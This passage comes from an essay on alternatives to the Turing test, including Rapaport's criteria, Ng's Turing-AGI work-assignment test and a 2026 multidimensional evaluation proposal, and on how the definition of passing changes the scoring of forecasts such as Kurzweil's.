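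Rapaport lists what such a judge should look for, including the ability to make plans, act without prompting, remember, revise beliefs and care about truth. He admits that models may already do some of these things. The same issue of The Batch describes models that navigate the web and take actions online, which seems to conflict with his view that they only react. His list is also hard to reconcile with his argument that judges should consider only a machine's output, because he objects that language models draw inferences without a "reasoning module", which no judge could see in a conversation.

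Ng's Turing-AGI Test keeps the Turing test's free questioning but doesn't require the machine to pass as human. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days, and either a machine or a skilled professional carries it out on a computer with internet access and video-call software. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Developers don't learn the assignment in advance, so they can't train a model specifically for it. Ng hopes the test would reduce exaggerated claims about AI, and says it would be good if every system failed.

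Ng's example of an assignment is to train as a call centre operator and then take calls. This is close to the telephone banking task in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which outsiders still can't score with confidence. Ng also leaves open how many judges and assignments to use, and how skilled the professional should be. Organisers would have to decide these details, as they did when Turing left similar gaps.

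A 2026 proposal in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and others abandons the idea of a single threshold for success. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre, they want evaluators to ask whether a system's strengths suit its role, whether working with it empowers people or erodes their skills, and whether its use benefits society. These are sensible questions for anyone deciding whether to use an AI system, but a forecaster could not answer them with one date and would have to make many narrower predictions. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports that participants at a conference on "the next Turing tests" took a milder view, agreeing that the test was not dead but had become "a limiting metaphor".

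Some scholars don't want to replace Turing's test. In a *Nature* comment of February 2026, summarised in Science And Sciencibility's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), four scholars looked at much the same machines as Marcus, took Turing's paper as their guide, and argued that artificial general intelligence had already arrived.

### One date, two verdicts

The definition of passing can determine whether a forecast was too early or too late. Kurzweil's 1990 range started in 2020, which can be treated as a forecast on its own. By the University of Reading's rule, a machine passed in 2014, so 2020 was six years too late. If passing means winning at least half of the games in a controlled three-party test, a machine passed in 2025, so 2020 was five years too early.

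The definition matters just as much for probability forecasts. Suppose that in 2010 someone gave an 80% chance of a pass by the end of 2020. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 under the 2014 rule, by which a machine passed, and 0.64 under the three-party rule, by which none did. The same forecast about the same machines looks excellent under one rule and badly overconfident under the other.
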